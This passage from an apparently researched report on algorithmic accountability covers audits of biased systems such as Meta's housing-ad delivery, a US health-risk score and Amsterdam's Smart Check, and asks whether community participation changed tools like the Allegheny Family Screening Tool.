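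A harm can also move to a later stage of the same process. Field experiments found that ride-hailing drivers treated passengers with typically Black names worse than others. One platform then hid passengers' names and photographs from drivers until they accepted a request. In *When Transparency Fails* (2021), Jorge Mejia and Chris Parker requested rides from accounts whose names and photographs signalled different races and genders, or support for gay and transgender people. Bias had disappeared at the request stage, but drivers could still cancel after seeing the profile, and they did so more often for non-white passengers and those who signalled such support.

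Suppose a ride-hailing platform changes what drivers see first, but their bias remains. They accept 90% of requests from both Black and white passengers, then cancel 10% of the accepted rides for Black passengers and 4% for white passengers. An audit of acceptance rates would find no disparity, even though 81% of Black passengers' requests would end in a ride, compared with about 86% of white passengers' requests.

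### Who measured the repair

Four other cases show how much the evidence of change depends on who had access to the system.

| System | Who had access | Who applied pressure | What changed | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health-risk score | Researchers with one hospital's patient records | The researchers, then New York regulators | The maker tried a revised score | The maker, working with the researchers |
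| Twitter's photo cropping | Users, then Twitter's own staff | Users and the press | Twitter dropped the algorithm | Twitter's staff, before it was dropped |
| Dutch student-grant checks | Journalists, then auditors with official statistics | Journalists and students' lawyers | The agency dropped its risk profile, and the government repaid students | Auditors, but only for the old profile |
| Meta's housing adverts | Academics posing as ordinary advertisers | Journalists, campaigners and the US Department of Justice | Meta adjusted who sees the adverts | A reviewer paid by Meta, then academics |

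In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a health-risk score that helps hospitals and insurers choose patients for extra support with complex illnesses. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the software predicted the cost of care and the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. If two patients have the same four chronic conditions, but one patient's care cost $8,000 last year and the other's cost $5,000 because they struggled to get appointments, such a score will tend to rank the second patient as less in need. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

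The researchers could see this only because they had health records as well as scores. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that they studied 49,618 patients at an academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black. An auditor who checked only whether the software predicted costs accurately could have approved it.

New York's financial regulator and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth, which owned the software, on 25 October 2019, the date of the journal issue that carried the study. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, they told the company to show that the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it. By then the maker had already worked with the researchers on a fix. Under the original score, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. In a test on about 3.7 million patients,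 a revised score that predicted health as well as cost reduced this gap by 84%. This is good evidence that the revised formula was better, but it doesn't show how many hospitals adopted it or how many more Black patients got help.

Repairing a system can make the next audit harder, as another medical tool shows. Hundreds of American hospitals used software from the company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an outside test of the software on 38,455 hospital stays. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Epic then rewrote the software and recommended that each hospital train it on its own patients. That may well make it more accurate, but if every hospital has its own version, one outside test can no longer establish how well they all work.

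Yee and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, measured the bias that users had suspected in its photo cropping. The algorithm departed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people over Black people, and by 8% in favour of women over men. These differences were smaller than the viral pictures might suggest. Twitter dropped the algorithm instead of trying to reduce them, so it did not need to test a repaired version.

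The Dutch case went further because it also reopened past decisions. The education agency DUO pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 it used a risk profile to choose which of them to check for fraud, based on their age, type of education and how far they lived from their parents. The profile didn't include ethnicity. In 2023 journalists asked lawyers about students accused of fraud and found that almost all of these students had a migration background. DUO suspended the profile. Because students who hire lawyers may not be typical, confirming that the selection had been unequal required official statistics on students' origins. In 2024 the education minister apologised, and the government announced about €61 million for more than 10,000 students. The payments made up for some of the harm, but they don't show whether DUO's later checks are fair, which would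 have to be measured separately.

### Meta's advertising system

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes several rounds of audits and remedies to Meta's advertising system before testing the latest remedy. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. A 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance required changes to the targeting tools, but another audit found that bias persisted in the replacement tools. Academics who ran paired adverts also found that Facebook's delivery system showed some adverts mostly to one race or gender, even when the advertiser chose a neutral audience.

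In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to change how it delivers housing adverts. Whenever Meta has space for an advert, it holds an automatic auction, which the advert with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

Meta usually sets the bid on the advertiser's behalf. Under the settlement, its Variance Reduction System checks who has seen a housing advert so far, then raises or lowers the bid for the next user to bring the audience closer to a target mix. The target is based on all the adverts that eligible users saw in the past 30 days. For gender, Meta measures the remaining difference like this:

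variance = ½ × (difference in men's share + difference in women's share)

If the target is 50% men and 50% women, and the actual audience is 40% men and 60% women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the views from women to men to hit the target. Among housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% must have a variance of 10% or less by gender, and 81% must meet the same limit by estimated race.

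The consulting firm Guidehouse verifies whether Meta meets these figures. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, though the Department of Justice had to consent. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals Meta supplies. It runs no test adverts and receives no information about costs, so it can catch errors in Meta's arithmetic more easily than errors in its data.

Imana and colleagues point out that a company could meet these targets without helping many people. The settlement counts views rather than viewers, so an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. It also counts every advert equally, whatever its size. In a sample of 32,867 political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all views. If housing adverts follow a similar pattern, Meta could leave most views uncorrected and still satisfy the 81% target for race. These gaps in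 the terms aren't evidence that Meta exploits them.

### Testing the remedy

To test the system itself, the researchers ran each advert twice, once with a housing label, which switches the system on, and once without. They used adverts for products such as hair care, golf and university courses, because Meta can reject a housing advert that lacks the label. Each advert had a budget of $20 and an audience drawn from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Six adverts, two characteristics (race and gender) and three repetitions gave 36 pairs.

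By the settlement's measure, the remedy worked. It reduced the variance by race from above 10% in all 18 pairs to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. There was less variance by gender to reduce, since 15 of the 18 adverts were already below 5% without the remedy.

Outsiders can't see the target mix, so Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the audiences of the adverts that had the system switched on. This assumption favours Meta, because those adverts were likely to be close to their own average. The experiment shows that the system makes the audiences of different adverts much more alike, but it can't show that Meta aims for the right mix.

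On average, switching on the system also reduced adverts' reach by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-care advert, both groups saw less of it. Researchers call this "levelling down". For example, an advert that used to reach 600 women and 400 men might now reach 380 of each, which closes the gap by reducing reach for both groups.

This loss was avoidable. Imana and colleagues split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of tests, these campaigns reached more people in each group than Meta's system did for the same money. They don't offer this approach as a finished solution, partly because most advertisers don't know the race of their audience. Meta already estimates race for its own system, so it could split the budget for advertisers.

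Meta also voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit, where the settlement doesn't apply. When the researchers gave the hair-care advert a housing label, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label, the share was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% without a label, and the variance stayed above the 10% limit for housing. The test used only one advert and three audiences, but it compares the same company's response with and without a legal duty, which few other studies can do.

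### Why organisations abandon algorithms

Some organisations respond to criticism by abandoning a system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms in areas such as policing, welfare, hiring and education. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems.

These cases don't show a success rate of 60%, because campaigns that failed quietly would rarely appear among them. The researchers looked for cases in databases of AI incidents, in articles about resistance to algorithms and through experts, then kept those with enough public documents to reconstruct what had happened. They also counted a system as abandoned if at least one organisation had given it up. For example, the predictive policing company PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, lost its contract with Los Angeles but still had dozens of other cities as customers.

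The cases are more useful for comparing how quickly different campaigns succeeded. Companies dropped consumer products sooner than public bodies dropped systems that make decisions about people, many of whom didn't know the system existed. Chatbots and other stand-alone products were also easier to withdraw than software that a bureaucracy relied on. When courts struck down algorithms that allocated home care, officials had to find and train human assessors.

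Organizations often acted soon after publicity. Oregon's human services department spent four years piloting software that predicted child maltreatment. It decided to stop two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about the tool, and after a US senator had asked about racial bias. Zoom ignored complaints that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin until one tweet went viral. It then invited the person who posted it to a private call, which left everyone else unsure what Zoom had promised.

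Courts could force a reluctant organisation to act, but all the cases that went through courts or regulators took much longer, often years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement over cuts to their care. The settlement restored the original budgets of everyone whose care the algorithm had cut, but in most of the cases, the organisation never reconsidered the decisions the algorithm had already made. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, but not to hundreds of others in the same position.

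Johnson and colleagues studied what led to each decision, not how people fared afterwards, so their cases can't show whether an algorithm's replacement was fairer.

### Which audits have consequences

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) started with audits and looked for their effects. They collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, mostly audits but some about auditing, and examined the work of journalists, campaign groups, law firms, regulators and consultants. They concluded that only some audits lead to accountability.

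Academic audits seldom had a visible effect. Most papers only measured a problem such as bias. Only 14% of the abstracts for audits of products, models and algorithms mentioned accountability, and few papers included a demand for a specific change. Journalists had the most impact. Their investigations prompted new laws, lawsuits and changes to products. Campaign groups were also effective, often by going to court. The effects of audits by consultants were usually unclear, partly because consultants publish little about them.

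Birhane and colleagues attribute these differences less to the quality of the measurements than to who did the audit and how they used its findings. An audit was more likely to have consequences if it named a company, made a specific demand and came from people who worked with those affected. It mattered less whether the auditor was inside or outside the company, or whether the audit came before or after release. Gender Shades fits this pattern, since it named the companies it audited and gave them a deadline.

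The comparison is uneven, though, because the two samples were chosen differently. The 341 papers came from a wide search of conference proceedings, including little-known work. For journalism, the researchers chose two of the most prominent organisations, ProPublica and The Markup. Even for these two, an impact could mean anything from media coverage to a new law. A fairer comparison would use an equally broad sample of newspaper investigations, including those that nobody followed up.

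### Publicity, law, customers or engineers

Publicity is the most common explanation for change, and some of the timing suggests more than coincidence. But researchers find most of their cases through press coverage, so publicity is likely to appear important. Publicity can also coincide with larger events. In June 2020, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all restricted sales of facial recognition to the police. Gender Shades had made the technology's errors well known, and the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* counts these restrictions among the project's effects, but it also mentions the murder of George Floyd and growing opposition to surveillance. No comparison can separate these causes, because they affected every company at the same time.

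The evidence for the effect of law is better, because Meta's housing adverts changed far more than its job and credit adverts. Birhane and colleagues also note that the hiring company HireVue stopped using facial analysis only after campaigners filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission. An audit that HireVue had commissioned hadn't been enough by itself. But companies under legal pressure may do what a settlement measures and little more. Meta, for example, met a target for views while the number of people who saw the adverts fell.

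Gender Shades may have put pressure on companies through their customers, because it compared three competitors in the same table. A software developer who read it could switch from IBM to Microsoft. Patients and benefit claimants can't switch, which may be one reason public bodies take longer to abandon their algorithms. The effect of customers is hard to distinguish from that of publicity, since customers usually learn about an audit from the news.

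Some engineers probably wanted to fix the problem anyway. Better gender classification for darker-skinned women also made the products more accurate overall, so the companies had little reason to resist. The maker of the health-risk score worked on a repair before any regulator wrote to it. In such cases, an audit may give engineers the measurement they need to justify the work to their managers. An audit alone is less likely to bring about a repair that costs money. Meta's remedy, for example, came from a lawsuit, and advertisers bear much of its cost.

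These explanations can all be true of the same case. The famous cases are also a poor guide to how often audits succeed. Suppose auditors publish 1,000 audits, 50 of which lead to a change, and the press covers 40 of those 50 and 40 of the other 950. Anyone who studied only the 80 famous audits would find that half had succeeded, when the true figure is 5%. Researchers can also undercount successes, because a company may quietly fix a problem and never mention the audit.

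Researchers could avoid both errors by deciding in advance which systems to retest and choosing at random which companies to name first. The auditors could send every company its own results privately, name half the companies, and retest them all before naming the rest. If naming had no effect, a test of six companies would show all three named companies improving more than all three unnamed ones only one time in 20. With 20 companies, the two groups could overlap considerably and the difference could still count as evidence.

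This design would leave customers of the unnamed companies unaware of a known problem for a while. The delay could be short, since all three companies in Gender Shades released new versions within about six months. But the delay would be hard to justify for a tool that decides who gets medical care.

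## Does community involvement change what is built or deployed?

Organisations often treat community involvement as a success once people have attended a meeting, even if nothing changes afterwards. The example of the invented city's fraud model illustrates four outcomes that are easy to confuse.

| Outcome | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| People were heard | Claimants tell the benefits office that a six-week stop leads to evictions | The participants' own account of what they said, and to whom |
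| The record shows their concern | The office's report mentions evictions | The report |
| The design changed | The office keeps paying people during investigations | The old and new rules, and evidence that claimants prompted the change |
| The project stopped | The council drops the model | The decision and the reasons for it |

The first two outcomes don't guarantee the others, and a design can also change for reasons unrelated to community involvement. For example, if the office kept paying people because a court ordered it to, the claimants' workshop would not be the cause.

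### Why companies involve people

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares the goals of stakeholder involvement in official guidance with what companies do. The researchers read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involvement partly to give affected people more power over decisions. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, mostly about one system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them.

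The reasons people gave in the survey were mostly commercial.

| Reason for involving people | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Understand their needs | 58% |
| Understand their concerns | 52% |
| Make the system easier to use | 48% |
| Fit customers' expectations | 41% |
| Meet legal requirements | 28% |
| Increase public trust | 14% |
| Give agency to people the system affects | 11% |

Companies mainly involved typical users (58%) and experts in the field (23%). Although 28% of respondents (about 36 people) said their system affected the general public, only 4% (about five) had involved the public. At least 31 respondents had therefore worked on a system that affected the public without involving it. Kallina and colleagues found no significant link between whether a system affected a group and whether the company involved that group. But so few companies involved these groups that the test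 could easily have missed a link.

Involvement also tended to come late. The most common methods were prototype testing and usability testing, done after the company had settled what the system was for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objective together with its users or other affected people. Eight said that feedback could conflict with the company's commercial interests. One had reported serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers cared only about possible damage to the company's reputation.

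Most of the survey's respondents came from a paid research platform and may not represent the industry. The interviewees were volunteers who generally favoured more involvement, so other companies may well do less. Kallina and colleagues also cite a review of 80 research articles in which most academic projects involved people without letting them influence the main objectives.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

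A public body that can take children from their parents has less excuse for ignoring the people it affects than a company, which can say that its first duty is to customers. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help staff decide whether to investigate reports that a child may be neglected. According to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, these reports range from inadequate housing to poor hygiene. Reports of physical and sexual abuse go through a separate process.

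Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes how the first version worked. It combined more than 100 factors for each child from records of child protection, jail bookings, publicly funded mental health care and other services. It produced two scores from 1 to 20. One estimated the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years if the county investigated, and the other estimated the risk of a new report if the county didn't. Staff saw the highest score for any child in the report. The highest removal scores triggered an investigation unless a supervisor overrode them, and supervisors did this so often that the county investigated only 61% of these cases.

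Before the tool, staff had to search the records by hand. The county's researchers found that staff had dismissed about one in four of the cases the model would have sent for investigation, and had investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases. Erin Dalton, the department's director, argues that nobody should have to make about 15,000 such decisions a year with very imperfect information.

Allegheny County held six meetings about its Family Screening Tool. At the first three, it collected feedback from important outside organisations and funders. It invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, to three later open meetings on progress, the timetable and the results. The county also commissioned an ethics review and two evaluations. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's Department of Human Services describes community engagement as one step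 in this process and says the department now helps other places design such tools responsibly.

The department says that feedback from the meetings influenced the project throughout, but it gives no example in its account of them. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), one of the commissioned evaluations, reports that outsiders who attended found the presentations "encouraging" and "informative". That finding comes from very few people, because the evaluators interviewed only a dozen after the launch, and half of those were from the county's own child welfare office. The outsiders included a family court judge and a woman whose foundation the county had asked to fund the work. One outsider said the presentation had not changed in two years, which sounds closer to what Arnstein called informing than to consultation.

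Many parents may not have known there was a tool to discuss. Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, said in a 2022 Associated Press report, republished by the Pulitzer Center, that a lot of people didn't know the county used it.

### Poverty as a sign of risk

The best-known objection to the tool is that it treats poverty as a sign of danger to children. In *Automating Inequality*, Eubanks (2018) points out that the county has data on families who use public services, such as a public clinic, but not on those who pay for private help, such as a private therapist. Eubanks reports that Dalton said in an interview, "We definitely oversample the poor", but added that the data could still help protect children.

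Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argued that the official record left this objection out. They studied 22 documents about three American public systems, including eight about Allegheny. They checked each document for whether community members spoke in their own words, how officials described their contribution, and what was missing. The Allegheny documents described families only as people whose data the tool processed, never as participants. Pandey and Saxena also found no sign that the county had considered or rejected the argument that poverty should not count as risk.

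Pandey and Saxena argue that an agency can answer only for what it records, and that it decides before anyone speaks what kinds of input to record. A question about data security fits easily into a meeting report, but the demand that the county not score poor families at all doesn't, because it concerns neither the tool's accuracy nor its security. They call this the "legibility trap".

One of Pandey and Saxena's examples is the ethics review, *Ethical Analysis* (2017), in which Dare and Gambrill supported the tool largely because it was more accurate than existing practice. Dare and Gambrill also argued that failing to use the most accurate measure would itself raise ethical problems. Pandey and Saxena object that this replaced the question of whether the county should treat poverty as a risk with the question of whether its data could predict what would happen to a child.

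Recording an objection may still achieve little. In Detroit, opponents of police facial recognition testified at public hearings that the technology was racially biased, but the city council voted in September 2020 to extend the contract.

### The county's defence, and what documents can't show

The county defends the tool mainly by pointing to its results. The Stanford evaluation it commissioned found that the tool identified more children who needed help without increasing the overall rate of investigations, and narrowed the gap between Black and white children in the share of cases opened. Rittenhouse (2026) also found that the tool reduced racial disparities in decisions to investigate and in removals from home.

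Pandey and Saxena cite a third study that seems to contradict the first two. It found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in decisions to investigate, which staff reduced to 9% by using their own judgement. The findings are compatible because the first two studies compare the county before and after it introduced the tool, while the third compares the tool's scores with what staff did with them. None of the three tests whether the county should treat poverty as a sign of risk.

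The county has partly answered that objection by saying that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families. Eubanks replied that benefits must therefore have raised the score for the other 55%, although benefits could have made no difference for some of them. In November 2018 the county replaced the first version of the tool with one that doesn't use benefits data at all. The county said it did this because its current benefits data no longer matched the data used to build the original model, though the change could be read as a concession to critics. The new version still uses child welfare, jail and juvenile probation records.

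The official record also contains more than Pandey and Saxena suggest. Hornby Zeller Associates reported that people at the meetings had raised the possibility that the tool would maintain or worsen "racial or socioeconomic disparities". The evaluators described how the county dealt with race, which it left out of the model, but gave no specific answer to the concern about poverty, which is close to Eubanks's. They also listed "consumer groups" among those invited to the presentations, and these groups could have included families.

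Another weakness of the comparison is that Pandey and Saxena's documents include one written by a community group for Detroit and one for Oakland, but none for Allegheny. Pandey and Saxena rely on published research for the views of affected families there, including a study based on workshops in 2018. Toi Āria's *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* describes these workshops, whose 83 participants included families, child welfare staff and service providers. The workshops took place two years after the tool's launch, so the county's earlier documents could not have covered them. Two of the study's authors, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had also helped build the tool, so at least some of its designers knew about the families' concerns, regardless of what the county recorded.

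Documents can show what officials chose to record, but not everything people said at a meeting, whether anyone thought about it later, or whether writing it down would have changed the decision. Minutes would help, and Lipton requested them from the county under Pennsylvania's public records law (*Allegheny Family Screening Tool RFP Responses and Development Materials*). Interviews with families who attended, or wanted to, would help more.

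### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients before it used Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned the model after a trial. Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had claimed before, and left out age, gender and nationality. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025.

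In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, even though it didn't use nationality. The developers then reweighted the past cases in its training data, which greatly reduced the gap. They still had to choose which kind of error to equalise, since a model usually can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once.

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The council objected to the idea of scoring welfare applicants for possible fraud. The city went ahead with a pilot anyway.

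In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications over roughly three months. The model was biased again, but now it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants. The city also couldn't show that the model was better than its caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate, and it ended the project.

The pilot's results best explain why the city stopped Smart Check. If the objection from the welfare recipients' council had been decisive, the city would not have run a pilot. The fairness work helped indirectly, because the city had already decided which groups to compare and so noticed when the model failed. The council may have made officials more cautious, but it is impossible to tell by how much. If the pilot had gone well, the city could have adopted the model without answering the council's objection.

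Ending the project did not make the old process fair. Caseworkers went on choosing which applications to investigate, with whatever biases they already had.

### When participation did change a design

Participation clearly changed the Allegheny tool at least once, but the participants were county staff. The designers had left the current allegation out of the first version because they thought staff should weigh it separately. Staff who took the calls asked for it to be included. The county agreed, partly to increase their confidence in the score, and the second version went into use with the change. Staff feedback also contributed to dropping the score that predicted new reports.

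Staff had leverage that families lacked. A parent reported by a neighbour could not refuse to be scored, but staff could override the tool, and in the first version they did so for more than a third of the children it rated highest-risk. The county needed the staff's cooperation for the tool to make any difference.

The county also says that families shaped Hello Baby, a later programme that uses data to identify families and offer them support. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Community Engagement* (2020) describes discussions with families, service providers and others from 2017 onwards, and states that "all input was incorporated". If participants disagreed about anything, the county can't have done everything they asked. The claim would be more convincing if the county named one feature that families had changed.

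In a Montréal project, participants' input can be traced much more clearly to a finished model. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes two years of work with 30 community organisations on a program that generates pictures of public spaces. The organisations suggested 634 concepts, which the project reduced to six criteria. People then used these criteria to make 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and Mushkani used the results to adjust an existing image model.

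At a later workshop, residents compared pictures from the adjusted model and the original 2,100 times. They preferred the adjusted model in 700 comparisons and the original in 300, and had no preference in the other 1,100. They therefore chose the adjusted model in 70% of the comparisons where they had a preference, but in only a third of the total. Participation changed what the model produced, but in just over half of the comparisons the change made no clear difference to residents. The workshop doesn't show whether planners used the pictures to change a street.

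People sometimes have more influence when they organise themselves than when they join an official process. In St Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers successfully campaigned to block an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system, according to *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022).

### Legitimacy without power

Critics worry that consultation can leave people worse off than no consultation. Suppose the invented city's benefits office invites 15 claimants to a workshop, ignores what they say and tells the council committee that it has "consulted claimants". Committee members may then ask fewer questions than they would have without the workshop. Arnstein called this sort of exercise tokenism in 1969. Pandey and Saxena go further, arguing that where the state mainly monitors and disciplines people, consultation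 can make it look as if people consented to being harmed.

They also argue that asking people for testimony and never properly responding is itself harmful, because it wears down their ability to take part in politics. Their main evidence is the experience of Tawana Petty, who campaigned for years against facial recognition in Detroit and described herself as "beyond exhausted". One campaigner's experience makes the idea plausible but doesn't show how common the harm is.

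Supporters of participation reply that organisations should involve people earlier and pay them. Both suggestions make sense, because Kallina and colleagues found that companies mostly consulted people when only small changes were still possible, and unpaid work favours people with time and money to spare. The Los Angeles wildfire study involved people early and paid them. But none of these studies compares early, paid involvement with the usual kind, so the claim that it works better is untested.

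Early involvement also doesn't determine who makes the decision. Amsterdam's council gave its opinion before the pilot, but the city was free to disregard it. Pandey and Saxena say a single project could disprove their argument if good design methods alone, without any outside legal authority, had given a community real control over a public AI system in use. They found no such project in the research they reviewed. The changes that Allegheny's staff won come fairly close, but the staff were already part of the institution.

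### A veto, a duty to answer and a ledger

Oakland, California, is Pandey and Saxena's example of participation with legal force. Under a city ordinance, the council can approve new surveillance technology only after considering a recommendation from the Privacy Advisory Commission and deciding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Four features make this stronger than the meetings in Allegheny:

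- The rule exists before anyone proposes a particular system.
- The commission is independent of the police.
- The city has to justify the technology.
- The police must report on its use every year.

Even so, the commission only advises, and the elected council has the power to say no. The commission's nine members are volunteers with no full-time staff to gather information. A lawsuit in 2021 alleged that the police and the city attorney had failed to provide documents the commission requested. Detroit passed a similar ordinance the same year, requiring a public hearing and a council vote, but the police can bypass this process in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves.

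These ordinances try to make participation binding, but Pandey and Saxena's analysis covers the rules and records and doesn't measure how often the rules led a city to reject or change a system. A stronger version would give affected people a veto. In the invented city, a claimants' panel could refuse the fraud model even if the council wanted it. That would protect claimants better, but it would also let a small panel overrule elected councillors on how to protect public money, so the choice of panel members would matter a great deal.

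A less drastic option would be a duty to answer, requiring officials to respond to each objection in writing and give reasons. Allegheny County already does this for some critics. Its Department of Human Services' *Ethical Analysis* (2019) formally replies to its ethics reviewers, who had supported the tool, and the county also replied publicly to Eubanks. In *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, the ACLU reports that the tool could rate households that include disabled people as higher risk, and found that other designs might discriminate less with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The ACLU says it sent its analysis to the county and the designers for comment and never received a response.

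Europe's online platform audits suggest that a duty to answer would be most useful where another body can act on a bad answer. X had to answer its auditor's recommendations and rejected the largest ones, but it also had to publish its reasons, which a regulator could then examine.

A court can compel answers, which a public meeting can't do. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a disabled couple's lawsuit alleging that Allegheny's child welfare agency took their child because of their disabilities. The named defendants are all people, but NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the agency's algorithm, expects the algorithm to come under scrutiny in the case too.

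Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "participation ledger" that would make it harder to claim without evidence that participants had influence. This shared digital record would link each contribution to any change it caused, and each change to a test that anyone with access can repeat. For example, if residents complained that an image generator leaves out wheelchair-accessible paths, the ledger would record the complaint, the developer's fix, and a set of prompts to run on every later version of the model.

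If a later version failed the test, a community representative could use a "capability voucher" to ask for that function to be paused until the developer fixed it. Contributors could also earn credits, and possibly payment, each time their test caught a problem. The vouchers would be binding only where the organisation running the system had agreed to honour them, for instance in its contract with a vendor.

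Mushkani examined the public documents of four urban AI projects to see whether they already recorded what the ledger would need. Only one project clearly stated how it paid participants. Three partly linked particular contributions to particular changes, but none did so fully. The finding is useful even if nobody adopts the ledger, because these projects took participation seriously.

Nobody has yet tested the ledger in a working public system. Mushkani checked only that software could store and validate sample entries. A proper trial would test, as Mushkani proposes, whether an outside reviewer could trace a complaint to a change within a reasonable time, and whether vouchers delayed the release of a faulty system. Mushkani also warns that organisations might fill in the ledger without giving up any power.

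The ledger would also suit some objections better than others. A complaint about missing wheelchair paths is easy to turn into a repeatable test, and a demand that Allegheny's scores not rise when a family receives public benefits would be too. But Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to the city scoring applicants for suspected fraud at all, and that objection can't be turned into a test that a better model could pass. The ledger could record it, but only someone with the power to refuse the system could act on it.
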